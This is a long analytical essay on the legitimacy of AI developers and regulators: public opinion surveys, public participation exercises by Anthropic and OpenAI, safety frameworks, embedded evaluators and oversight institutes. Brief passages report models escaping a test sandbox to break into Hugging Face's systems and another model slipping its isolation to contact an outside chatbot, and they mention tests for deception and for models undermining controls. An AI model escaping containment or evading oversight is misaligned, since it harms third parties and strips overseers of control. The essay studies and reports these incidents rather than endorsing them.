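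Net trust in ChatGPT is between 50 and 73 in Brazil, India and South Africa, where people did not favour government rule-making, and between 11 and 22 in Britain, Germany and the United States, where they did. People who trust the companies may be more willing to let them write the rules. For Brazil and South Africa, Lundgren and Tallberg suggest instead that people look to private bodies where the state is less able to govern a complex technology. Six countries are too few to tell which explanation is right.

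Differences between individuals give some support to the first explanation. Respondents with high trust in technology companies preferred government rule-making only slightly, and less strongly than others did, but they were no less likely to agree that AI requires regulation. Trust in government and left-right ideology also made no difference to whether people agreed that AI requires regulation, but people who saw AI as risky, or knew more about it, supported regulation more.

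These comparisons are exploratory and correlational. If they hold up, the public would still demand regulation of a developer it trusted, but it might object less to that developer helping write the rules. Experiments on private self-regulation test that possibility more directly.

Who makes the rules also seems to matter most to elites. Lundgren and Tallberg compared people who had a high level of education, a high income and a professional or managerial job with people who had none of these. The elite group's preference for government was 8.6 points stronger, and its preference for safety was 8.5 points weaker. Officials and researchers tend to belong to this elite, so they may overestimate how much other people care who writes the rules.

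### A preferred rule-maker is not a fair process

Even a strong preference for government would not be evidence about procedural justice. The proposals shown to respondents specified who would write the rules, but not whether the rule-maker would listen to the public, apply consistent criteria, publish its reasons or allow appeals.

People might choose government because they see it as neutral, since it has no AI product to sell, or because they expect it to get results, since it can punish companies that break the rules. The experiment stated each proposal's objective separately, so respondents did not have to guess whether a government would aim for safety, but they still had to guess how well its rules would work.

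Respondents in the experiment were choosing among future arrangements, so none of them received an unwelcome decision. In the Swedish experiments, whether experts or elected representatives had made a decision rarely affected whether people accepted it. People may well prefer government rules to company rules in general and still resist a particular rule they dislike.

Lundgren and Tallberg argue that regulation is more likely to win trust and compliance if it matches public preferences, citing Tyler's *Why People Obey the Law* among other works. Tyler's book is an odd source for this claim, because getting the rules one wants is a matter of outcome favourability, which mattered less than fair treatment in his Chicago survey. Their experiment measured which proposals people supported, not whether they would comply with them.

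### Who should answer for an AI system, and to whom

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing a procedure in *When artificial intelligence meets accountability*. In their vignette experiment, 978 Chinese participants imagined they were about to receive a welfare payment. An AI system built by a private company calculates the amount, and social security office staff confirm it. The vignette raises the question of what happens if there are mistakes, then describes who must account for the system and to whom.

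The AI system itself, its developers or the officials who operate it had to give the account. They answered to political leaders, experts or citizens. Each participant read three of the nine combinations, chosen at random, and rated fairness, acceptance and trust on seven-point scales. The differences in trust were as follows:

| Comparison | Difference in trust (points) | In standard deviations |
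|---|---|---|
| Humans rather than the AI system give the account | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Operators rather than developers give it | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Citizens rather than political leaders receive it | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| Citizens rather than experts receive it | 0.18 | 0.13 |

Acceptance and fairness followed much the same pattern, except that developers did not seem significantly fairer than the AI system. All the effects are smaller than the effect in the New Jersey traffic stops, which was a fifth of a standard deviation. This may be because no payment goes wrong in the vignettes. Wang, Zhang and colleagues expect people to care more about accountability after a real failure, which is plausible, but they didn't test it.

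The sample is another weakness, because the researchers excluded 694 of the 1,672 people they recruited, mostly for failing to identify who had to account to whom after reading a vignette. If some combinations were harder to remember than others, these exclusions could have undone part of the random assignment.

The experts' poor result is surprising, because American Facebook users rated expert panels above juries of other users. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had also expected experts to do better than citizens. They suggest that Chinese people associate experts with the government and its interest in efficiency. Technical expertise may therefore give a safety institute legitimacy in some countries but not in others.

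The study also suggests that people want an explanation from whoever used the AI on them, more than from the company that built it. That makes sense for a welfare payment, where the welfare office makes the final decision. When a developer releases a dangerous model, there may be no such office between the developer and the people affected.

### What pollsters ask about process

Most poll questions about AI companies concern competence or character. YouGov's *How much confidence, if any, do you have in artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026) asks Britons whether the companies can control their models and stop people using them to hack confidential data. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI* (2026) asks Americans how trustworthy they find the people in charge. Someone could think a company competent and its leaders honest but still object that it never consults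 anyone.

Morning Consult came nearer to the elements of fair process in May 2026, when it gave 1,048 American adults a list of favourable and unfavourable statements about US AI companies. None of the statements was designed to test procedural justice theory, but some of them roughly match its terms:

| Aspect of fair process | Nearest statement about AI companies | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
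| Transparency | They are upfront about their products' limitations and risks | 13% |
| Trustworthy motives | They sincerely want to limit the harm their products could do | 13% |
| Correctability | They respond quickly when their products cause harm | 13% |
| Voice | They dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns about AI risks | 33% |
| Neutrality | They put profit before the public good | 31% |

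Respondents apparently picked out a few statements and passed over others that they might have accepted if asked directly. No statement got more than 39%, and only 38% agreed that the companies' products threaten jobs, whereas 64% of Americans told YouGov a month earlier that AI would reduce the number of jobs. The 13% for transparency therefore does not mean that the other 87% think companies hide the risks. Comparing the statements with one another is safer, and on that basis the companies do badly on process. More people credited them with making information easier to find (31%) than with being candid about risks (13%).

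These questions are an especially loose measure of voice, since a company could consult people widely and still play down their concerns. Developers have run public consultations, but none of the questions measures whether people have heard of these consultations or feel that anyone listened. A British survey for the innovation charity Nesta comes a little closer to measuring voice. According to TechRound, 46% said public backing matters most before AI goes into public services, and 18% said saving money. But "backing" could mean that most people agree with the plan, whether or not anyone asked them beforehand.

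YouGov asked Americans how much they trusted AI to make unbiased decisions. 32% trusted it at least a fair amount, and 56% trusted it not much or not at all. The question was about AI itself rather than the companies that develop it, and a company could build an unbiased model and still choose a release date that serves its own interests.

Questions about regulators are just as hard to interpret. The AI Index figures measure trust in governments to regulate "responsibly" or "effectively", words that mix fairness with competence. An American who thinks regulators favour the industry and one who thinks they don't understand AI would both report a lack of trust, though the first problem calls for more neutrality and the second for more technical staff. None of these questions mentions a safety institute, and many people would probably have no opinion of one.

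The most important missing evidence is an experiment that randomises the procedures of an AI developer or a safety institute and then measures its legitimacy. Neither Lundgren and Tallberg nor Wang, Zhang and colleagues ran one. Researchers could describe to participants a company's decision on whether to release a powerful model. In some versions the company would decide alone, and in others it would first publish its reasons, hear from the public or let a safety institute test the model. The researchers would also randomise whether the company released the model or held it back.

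They could then ask people whether the decision was fair, whether they accepted it and whether the company had the right to make it. This would separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of the outcome, as the Swedish experiments did for public decisions. Without such a test, the claim that fairer procedures would make OpenAI or the AI Security Institute more legitimate rests on analogies with police forces, councils, employers and social media platforms.

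### Opposition to data centres

TechRadar's *It's not just you* reports that several US states, cities and regions have imposed moratoriums on new data centres. A moratorium can delay a company's plans, which opposition in a poll does not do by itself. British adults are also more likely to oppose a new AI data centre in their area (48%) than to support one (20%).

The stated reasons for the moratoriums are about outcomes, namely limits on energy, water and land. Some residents may also have welcomed the moratoriums because they objected to how officials had dealt with the companies, for example by negotiating in private, but the official reasons might not mention such objections.

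Moratoriums are also weak evidence about the legitimacy of AI developers. Governments impose them, so they reflect public opinion only indirectly. And some residents might have opposed any large industrial building that used as much water and power.

A moratorium also can't show whether a fair hearing would have persuaded people to accept a data centre they didn't want. To find out, researchers would need to compare towns where officials approved a data centre after open hearings with similar towns where officials approved one without such hearings.

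## Public participation run by AI developers

Since 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI have both asked members of the public how an AI model should behave, and then decided for themselves what to do with the answers. Such exercises give participants a voice, but a company can easily do that without giving them any influence over its decisions.

### Anthropic's public constitution

Anthropic trains its model, Claude, on a written set of principles that it calls a constitution. In the original method, the model criticises its own answers and rewrites them to fit the principles, and an AI model judges which of two answers fits them better. Anthropic's staff chose the first set of principles.

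In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that works on public input into technology, let members of the public write a different set of principles for an AI model. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe the exercise in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). About 1,000 Americans, recruited to resemble the adult population, used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

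The organisers removed statements that they considered hateful, irrelevant or technically infeasible. They kept those with broad support across the groups that emerged in the voting, merged near-duplicates and reworded the rest for use in training. They left out statements that divided people, such as competing claims about whether an AI should put the common good before individual liberty. About half the ideas in the finished constitution matched those in Anthropic's own. The public version put more weight on objectivity and on making AI accessible to people with disabilities.

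Anthropic then trained one model on each constitution. The two models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's version showed less bias across nine social categories, such as age and religion. Because these tests measured what the exercise produced, they can't show whether participants, or Americans who had never heard of the exercise, considered the new constitution more legitimate than the old one.

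Participants had a lot of influence over the research model, although the organisers decided who could take part, which statements to keep and how to word the principles. They had much less influence over the product. When Anthropic released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it credited the exercise with one additional principle, on respect for disability rights.

In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the list of principles with a long document explaining the character and values it wants Claude to have. Anthropic says its staff wrote the document with feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models. Its announcement mentioned no public survey or vote. The new format may also make an exercise like the one in 2023 harder to repeat, since voting on short statements suits compiling a list better than writing a long, connected argument.

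### OpenAI's grants and survey

OpenAI began its work on public participation in May 2023 by offering ten $100,000 grants to outside teams to design and test democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave. Nearly 1,000 teams applied. OpenAI said at the outset that the results would not bind the company.

One of the funded teams did measure legitimacy. In *What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman asked 500 Americans how ChatGPT should respond to three divisive questions, including a request for advice about abortion. A chatbot asked participants what values lay behind their answers, and they then judged which values were wiser in a given situation. About 89% felt well represented, and 89% considered the result fair even if their own value was not judged the wisest. However, the trial had no comparison group, and participants rated the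 team's method rather than a decision by OpenAI.

OpenAI then sought public input on its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In February 2025, OpenAI said that it wanted much broader public input and had been running pilot studies with around 1,000 people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), published that August, reports the largest exercise so far to feed into the Spec. About 1,000 people from 19 countries took part, all of whom could read English, and roughly a third lived in the United States.

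OpenAI showed each participant five to 20 prompts on subjects where people disagree about the right response, with four possible answers to each. Without reading the Spec, participants ranked the answers, explained their choices and wrote criteria for a good answer. An AI model then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec, so researchers could compare the two sets of rankings.

People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement by comparing the four answers in pairs, a random ranking would score 50%. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% is an imperfect measure of support for the Spec because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, which probably affected how it read the rules. A different model might have interpreted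 them differently.

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into new rules. In one, an AI model looked for patterns, proposed changes to the Spec and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and an AI model checked them against the participants' written reasons. The researcher noticed things that the automated method missed, such as how people want a model to respond to an indirect hint of suicidal intent, but the researcher's method would be hard to use with many more participants.

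OpenAI staff then weighed the proposals against safety policy, product changes already under way and risks the survey could not reveal. OpenAI adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company changed its guidelines on political content, refused to allow political content tailored to individuals and put off a decision on erotica. It did not ask participants whether the final proposals reflected what they meant.

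OpenAI names greater legitimacy as a key goal of the exercise, but concedes that a process with many automated parts "may not offer enough legitimacy" because people find such parts harder to interpret. It did not measure whether the exercise made anyone see the company as more legitimate. Agreement with the Spec doesn't show that it did, since someone may agree with a rule and still think that a company had no right to make it.

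The exercise also gave people the least influence over the most important rules. The Spec ranks its rules by authority, and OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt changes to higher-ranked rules. The highest include prohibitions on helping to cause catastrophes. Caution about these rules may be justified, because a company can learn little about risks to society as a whole from a survey about single conversations. But the public therefore had the most say over the lower-ranked rules, many of which are defaults that users can change for themselves.

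### Who wrote the latest version

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) explains who normally writes the spec. Anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of employees have contributed text, and a group from several departments approves the final version. Outsiders can send feedback through forms, publish criticism or take part in exercises like the 2025 survey. OpenAI says many changes since 2024 came from public feedback.

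In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI says that it writes the Spec and sets the boundaries within which developers and users direct the model (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). It is also asking people where they disagree with the balance it has struck (Constantin, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, 2026). Neither report mentions a public survey or panel that helped to draft the new version. Earlier feedback may well have shaped it, but OpenAI invited the public to respond after it had chosen the five values.

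Comments on a published version can still affect the next one. Mowshowitz (2026) published several within a week in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. When OpenAI retired its style guidance, it removed whole sections of the old Spec that told the model to love humanity and be curious. Mowshowitz objects that loving humanity is not a matter of style. People with no technical training could have had a useful opinion on whether an AI should aim to love humanity, and OpenAI could have asked them before removing the sections.

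The new structure may also make public influence harder to trace. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address. If a survey leads OpenAI to change a specific rule on political content, anyone can compare the old and new wording. Outsiders will find it much harder to tell whether putting slightly more weight on "care" in response to a survey has changed the model's behavior.

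Even a clear change to a rule has an effect only if models follow the new wording. When OpenAI tested its models on examples covering the Spec, GPT-4o, an older model, complied 72% of the time, and GPT-5.4 Thinking complied 87% of the time. A participant who had persuaded the company to change a rule would still sometimes get an answer that broke it.

### Whether losers accept a collective decision

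None of these exercises measured how people felt when a decision went against them. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) tested this for group decisions. It focused on "losers' consent", political scientists' term for whether people still accept a decision when they don't get the outcome they wanted.

The 181 participants, all living in the United States, voted online on three proposals: raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour, using race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and having companies strongly prioritise hiring domestically. Participants then learned that the decision had gone against their preference, whatever it was.

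Fulay and colleagues varied two things. Some participants had earlier talked for about 45 minutes with an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. Some also got to explore a chart of other interviewees before learning the result. The chart arranged people by how strongly an AI model predicted they would support the proposal, and participants could click on them to read about their lives and hear recordings of their voices. They had to look at three people, one from each third of the range of support. This produced four groups:

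| | Saw the chart | Saw only the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Gave an interview | 42 | 48 |
| Gave no interview | 44 | 47 |

Among people who had not been interviewed, those who saw the chart trusted the outcome more (by 0.71 standard deviations) and felt they understood the decision better (0.77). These effects are large compared with those in the traffic-stop trials. The effects on people's willingness to abide by the decision (0.34) and their sense that their input mattered (0.29) were smaller and not statistically significant at the usual threshold.

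The interview was the closest the experiment came to giving people voice alone. People who were interviewed felt more heard (0.51), but they did not trust the outcome significantly more. In a follow-up conversation, one of them admitted judging whether the organisers had listened by whether the decision went the right way. The Swedish experiments showed the same pattern.

Combining the interview with the chart worked less well than one might expect. To find the chart's effect on trust among people who had given an interview, add the interaction between the two, which was −0.53:

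0.71 − 0.53 = 0.18

The chart increased trust only about a quarter as much among people who had told the AI about their own lives. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these people felt more invested and so reacted more negatively when they lost. If so, a company that consults people at length and then decides against them may find them harder to satisfy than people it never consulted.

These numbers have several limitations. The groups were small, and the interview groups may have differed from the others from the start, because their members had agreed to a long interview and returned for a second session, while the researchers recruited the rest separately. The chart combined several features, including the recordings and the spread of opinion, so it is unclear which of them mattered. Since everyone lost, the experiment can't compare the effect of the chart with the effect of winning.

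The researchers had also selected the people on the chart so that their average predicted support matched the result. Someone who voted for the $30 minimum wage saw a group that mostly opposed it, and someone who voted against it saw one that mostly supported it. Part of the extra trust may come from participants believing that most people really did disagree with them, which would make the decision more credible without making the process fairer. Participants also placed more trust in a process whose outcome was fixed in advance. Fulay and colleagues set up the experiment this way to keep it controlled, but a company could produce the same effect by choosing which participants' stories to publish.

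### What participation is for

Advocates of public participation in AI development usually argue that it will lead to better AI. Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, think this argument is too weak, because if participation is only a means to good outcomes, a developer may drop it whenever another method works better. They cite the philosopher Holm, who argues that for referral decisions an algorithm's legitimacy depends entirely on how accurate and fair it is. On that view, a company with excellent experts and good data might have no reason to consult anyone else.

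Wielinga and Buijsman offer two relational arguments instead. They first argue from the psychological research that people affected by an AI system should have a chance to be heard by decision-makers who are willing to consider their needs and make that willingness clear. Their second argument draws on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who held that a just society lets people take part in determining their own actions and the conditions under which they act. They argue that people should help govern an AI system that shapes what they can do, because otherwise the developer dominates them, however well it treats them.

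Only the second argument, the one from domination, clearly requires giving participants influence over decisions. A developer could satisfy much of the first by listening carefully and explaining itself well, while still making every decision alone. The first argument also relies on evidence about what people perceive as fair, mostly from courts and similar settings. The Swedish experiments on policy decisions seem to weaken it, because changing the procedure rarely made people more willing to accept the result. They don't affect the argument from domination, which doesn't depend on how anyone feels.

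The company exercises help to show how the outcome-based and relational cases for public participation differ. Anthropic's test gives some support to the outcome-based case, since the model trained on the public's principles was less biased. But Anthropic could now get the same benefit by copying those principles without consulting anybody. OpenAI's 80% agreement weakens the outcome-based case further, because asking people improves the rules only a little if they mostly want what the staff had already written. On the relational view, people are entitled to a say even if consulting them doesn't improve the rules.

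Critics worry that these exercises give a company unearned legitimacy, meaning that people believe more strongly in its right to decide although nothing has strengthened that right. In 1969, the American policy analyst Sherry Arnstein arranged forms of participation on a ladder, from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She placed consultation in the middle, among forms of tokenism, because those consulted have no assurance that anyone will act on what they say. Applied to AI, the criticism is that a developer can hold a consultation, keep all the power and then present its rules as the public's.

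OpenAI's 2025 survey fits part of this description. The company chose the questions and made the final decisions, and its summary opened with the finding that people largely agreed with the Spec. It also has an interest in public approval, since one of the three goals at the start of the Spec, as OpenAI described it in March 2026, was to maintain its "license to operate". But OpenAI published the data for others to study, said that it had set some proposals aside, and listed the weaknesses of its method. It would have had little reason to do all this if it had only wanted public endorsement.

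The critics' argument also requires that the exercises made the companies seem more legitimate, and so far there is no evidence that they did. The companies didn't measure this, and Americans' low opinion of AI companies in 2026 suggests that the effect on the wider public has been small. Hirschl and Hudson's experiments on constitutions found some weak evidence that people respond to hearing about a fair process, but such an effect depends on publicity. The study by Fulay and colleagues comes closer to supporting the critics, because participants' trust rose even though they had no influence. A well-publicised consultation could perhaps raise trust in a developer in the same way, which raises the question of whether fair process pacifies people who ought to object.

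A 2019 experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that people value having influence even when they don't use it. An algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. Explaining how the algorithm worked did not make people think it was fairer, but letting them try other divisions, discuss them and overrule it did, even though 80% of the groups kept its division. Wielinga and Buijsman read this as evidence that people value being heard, but acknowledge that people may instead have tried the alternatives and found that the algorithm had already done well. In either case, the groups could change the result, whereas participants in OpenAI's survey could not.

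### How companies usually involve people

Most companies that develop AI are less ambitious about public participation than Anthropic or OpenAI. Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025), in *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, compared what guidance recommends with what companies do. They read 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including UN bodies, governments and campaign groups, and found that 26 of the organisations recommended participation as a way to rebalance decision-making power. They then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them.

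When asked why they involved outsiders, 58% of those surveyed said they wanted to understand people's needs, and 48% said they wanted to make the product easier to use. Only 14% mentioned increasing public trust, and 11% mentioned giving some control to the people affected. Companies mostly consulted the product's intended users, usually by having them test a prototype after managers or customers had made the main decisions.

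People outside the market were left out most often. Although 28% of respondents said their system affected the general public, only 4% had involved the public in its development, so at most one in seven of the systems said to affect the public had involved it. For people who were affected without using the system, the figures were 32% and 11%. Respondents were no more likely to involve either group when they expected the system to affect that group.

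Kallina and colleagues found that commercial pressure explains much of this. Eight of the ten interviewees said that what they learned from outsiders could conflict with their company's commercial interests. After one found serious risks to a vulnerable group, managers asked only about possible damage to the company's reputation. The sample is a poor guide to the largest developers, because the researchers recruited most respondents through a general survey platform and the interviewees were unusually keen on participation. If anything, the results understate the problem, since less interested staff probably do even less.

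By these standards, Anthropic and OpenAI were unusual in asking the public about values rather than asking customers about features. Anthropic asked before its research model had a constitution, so participants could propose their own principles. OpenAI asked people to react to prepared answers after it had already written its Spec, which is closer to testing a prototype.

A developer could answer the critics by giving participants some influence without letting them decide every rule. It could announce beforehand which questions the public would decide, or promise to adopt any proposal with enough support unless it published a specific reason for refusing. It could also ask participants whether the final wording reflected their views, which OpenAI acknowledges it did not do. To test the effect of influence, it could make the promise to adopt proposals to some groups and only consult others,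 then ask all the participants and a sample of outsiders whether the company had the right to decide. Comparing their answers could show how much of any gain in legitimacy comes from voice and how much from influence.

Even that would leave out the decisions with the highest stakes. The Spec and Claude's constitution govern how a model behaves once a company has built it. In their exercises, neither Anthropic in 2023 nor OpenAI in 2025 asked the public whether it should train a more powerful model, how much risk would be acceptable, or when a model was safe enough to release.

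## How neutral and open AI developers and overseers are in practice

AI companies decide for themselves what to train and when to release it, but they have published a fair amount about how they make these decisions. These documents matter because opinion surveys can't show whether an authority deserves its reputation, as the Volkswagen case showed. Whether a developer can be neutral about its own models depends largely on who sets the safety standard, who tests models against it, and who can overrule the result.

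### OpenAI's safety reviews

OpenAI sets its own standard in its *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), where it promises not to release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior staff, recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can approve or reject them. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions.

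OpenAI tightened its rules after July 2026, when models in a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, covers three stages in a model's life: research, use by staff and public release. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Reviewers assess the model and its safeguards, and OpenAI may stop training or hold back a release if the evidence is insufficient.

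OpenAI also wants to write "safety cases", which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those that other safety-critical industries use. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict. A good safety case would let a critic find the weak step in the company's reasoning, but it would do little for neutrality if only its writers' colleagues judged it.

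The Safety and Security Committee is the closest OpenAI has to an independent judge. It belongs to the board of the non-profit that oversees the company, and it can halt a release. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured a commitment that directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, in safety and security decisions. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in court that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice, that its requests for more information had held up other models, and that nobody had pushed back.

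The committee has used its power, but its independence is limited. In September 2026, Kolter was the only director of the non-profit who did not also sit on the company's board. Two new directors ran companies that were major OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee, whose members all work part-time, had any staff of its own. Nor could it establish whether anyone had told the committee, which can overrule only the decisions it knows about, of earlier escapes from test environments.

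OpenAI's handling of its Astra model shows both the strength and the weakness of judging one's own products. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. This was an inconvenient finding about a model it wanted to sell, so OpenAI's tests don't simply produce the results that suit it. But the company hadn't written the safeguards for Critical models. It had said it would update its framework before any model reached that level, but according to Not For Private Gain, it didn't. OpenAI therefore had to decide what would make Astra safe enough when it already had a strong commercial reason to set a low standard.

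### Outsiders inside the company

External testers used to see most models only shortly before release. The safety organisation Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face problem, which arose much earlier in development. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, followed Anthropic in pledging to give independent evaluators the same access as employees.

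Two months later, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which look for behaviour such as deception. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who would spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the controls on them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praised the choice of partners and noted that OpenAI had acted voluntarily, but concluded the arrangement fell short of Altman's pledge.

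By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said that OpenAI had reduced the assessment to "one part of one model's training" (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. Other researchers warned that Apollo might be unable to reach a definite conclusion (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026).

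OpenAI has a large say in what its examiners may examine. But its agreement with Apollo Research lets Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so OpenAI can't easily present a narrow check as a thorough one. Apollo cannot overrule OpenAI, and its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that such assessments may achieve little if companies give the findings little weight in their decisions.

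Neutrality also depends on a company's safety staff knowing the rules. OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff in autumn 2026. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that they followed the norms of the time, and that OpenAI was still writing its policies on outside contact while they worked with external investigators. They also say that nobody asked them about one of the circulating allegations, which concerned a board-level memo. This is only their account. If it is accurate, OpenAI gave them neither clear rules nor a chance to answer that allegation, and the people best placed to notice a problem now have reason to keep quiet.

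Outsiders can't always tell who does the testing, either. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its catastrophic-risk assessment team in July 2026. OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic has tried to limit the influence of profit through how it allocates votes. Fortune described the arrangement in October 2026, when the company filed to sell shares to the public. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, elects a majority of the board. On almost all other matters, the seven co-founders control 50.1% of the vote through a single share held by a company they own.

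Trustees with no stock gain less from a rushed release than ordinary investors would, and outside shareholders can't force Anthropic to put quarterly profits before safety. But the founders' share also protects them from everyone else. They have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would reduce their financial interest in the company's decisions but not their votes. Their control ends only after the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date but can be amended.

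The trust is the more promising half of this design for neutrality because it gives real power to people with less to gain. But a voting structure shows only who could stop a release, not whether they would. Kolter's testimony about OpenAI is more informative on that point because it concerns delays that actually happened. Neither company gives a vote to the people who would bear the risk if its models caused a disaster.

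### How independent the overseers are

A public overseer has no model to sell, so it should find it easier to be neutral. Its neutrality is still vulnerable because it depends on politicians and, where it has no legal powers, on the companies it tests.

| | UK AI Security Institute | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Directorate of the science and technology department | Part of the Department of Commerce | Part of the European Commission |
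| Access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary agreements | The Commission can demand information and access |
| Power over a release | None | None | The Commission can require a company to restrict or recall a model |

None of the three is as independent of political leaders as a court or central bank usually is. Their parent bodies fund them and also want their AI industries to grow. An official who finds a serious fault in a leading domestic model may therefore have to report it to a minister who had hoped to celebrate the model's launch.

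Politicians can change an overseer's job quickly. Ministers created the UK's AI Safety Institute without legislation and changed its mandate twice in 15 months, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), an assessment of several AI governance arrangements. In February 2025, they renamed it the AI Security Institute and excluded bias and discrimination from its work. There may be good reasons to concentrate on national security, but people who worry mostly about discrimination lost an overseer without a vote in Parliament.

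The EU AI Office has a much firmer legal basis, because the European Parliament passed the AI Act after extensive public consultation. But Rost cites criticism that the drafting of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models gave industry better access than it gave civil society groups. Some imbalance was probably inevitable, because companies know more about their models than anyone else. The Office could still publish who met its officials and which suggestions it adopted.

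### What the public gets to see

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers at Stanford and other universities, offers a rough measure of how open developers are. It scores companies out of 100, with one point for each kind of information they disclose, such as where their training data came from and how people use their models. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in the December 2025 edition. IBM scored 95 in that edition, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. The researchers had changed some of the indicators and the list of companies, so part of the fall may come from a harder test. The index also measures only disclosure, so a company could score high and still make badly biased decisions.

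The law now requires some disclosure. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training data, and those with the most powerful models must report serious incidents to the AI Office. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state. New York has passed a similar law. Incident reports go to officials, so the public often has to trust that the government has read and acted on them.

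California's law may also lead developers to commit to less, because they risk a penalty if they break the commitments in their published frameworks. In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet the Californian and European rules. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of OpenAI's older *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI commits to working with outside evaluators in the older document, but says only that it "may" seek their input in the new one. The new document also largely leaves out models that only staff use, although the Hugging Face attack came mainly from a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release.

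OpenAI's defence is that the two documents do different jobs. OpenAI (2026) says the *Preparedness Framework* remains the basis of its approach and includes practices that go further than the law requires. It also wants to be free to revise that framework as the science develops. This is partly reasonable, since a company that could be fined for breaking ambitious promises would soon stop making them. But it means California is least able to enforce the promises most relevant to a disaster.

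Disclosure of accidents also depends heavily on the company. Any OpenAI employee can propose that it publish an incident, but if staff disagree, the Safety Advisory Group decides, according to 日本時事新聞. The company has published some embarrassing details under its new approach. In September 2026, a model in training found a gap in its isolation and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI disclosed that its monitors detected this within 15 minutes and that a person began checking three minutes later, but that it took two and a half hours to stop the work. In the Hugging Face case, by contrast, OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and did so only after the victim had gone public.

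The institutes' records are mixed. The British institute publishes evaluation reports, a survey of trends in frontier models, and its testing software, Inspect, which anyone can use. Rost considers this more transparent than any voluntary regime. But if a company refuses to let the institute test a model before release, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. This gap would be easy to fix, and it matters because when the institute publishes nothing about a model, the public can't tell whether the model passed, failed, or was never tested.

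In 2025 CAISI published a detailed evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it found inferior to American models in performance and security. Its predecessor published tests of OpenAI and Anthropic models in 2024. An institute that reported fully on foreign models but said little about domestic ones could fail to be neutral even if every report was open and accurate.

### What can stay secret

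Overseers and developers have good reasons to withhold some results. A full account of how a model helped testers plan a biological attack would also help an attacker. Publishing the test questions would let developers train their models to pass, and describing a security flaw before anyone has fixed it could help people exploit it. OpenAI restricts some of its strongest cybersecurity and biology tools to vetted experts. An institute could similarly share sensitive test results with a few cleared outsiders, who could then say publicly whether they agreed with its conclusions.

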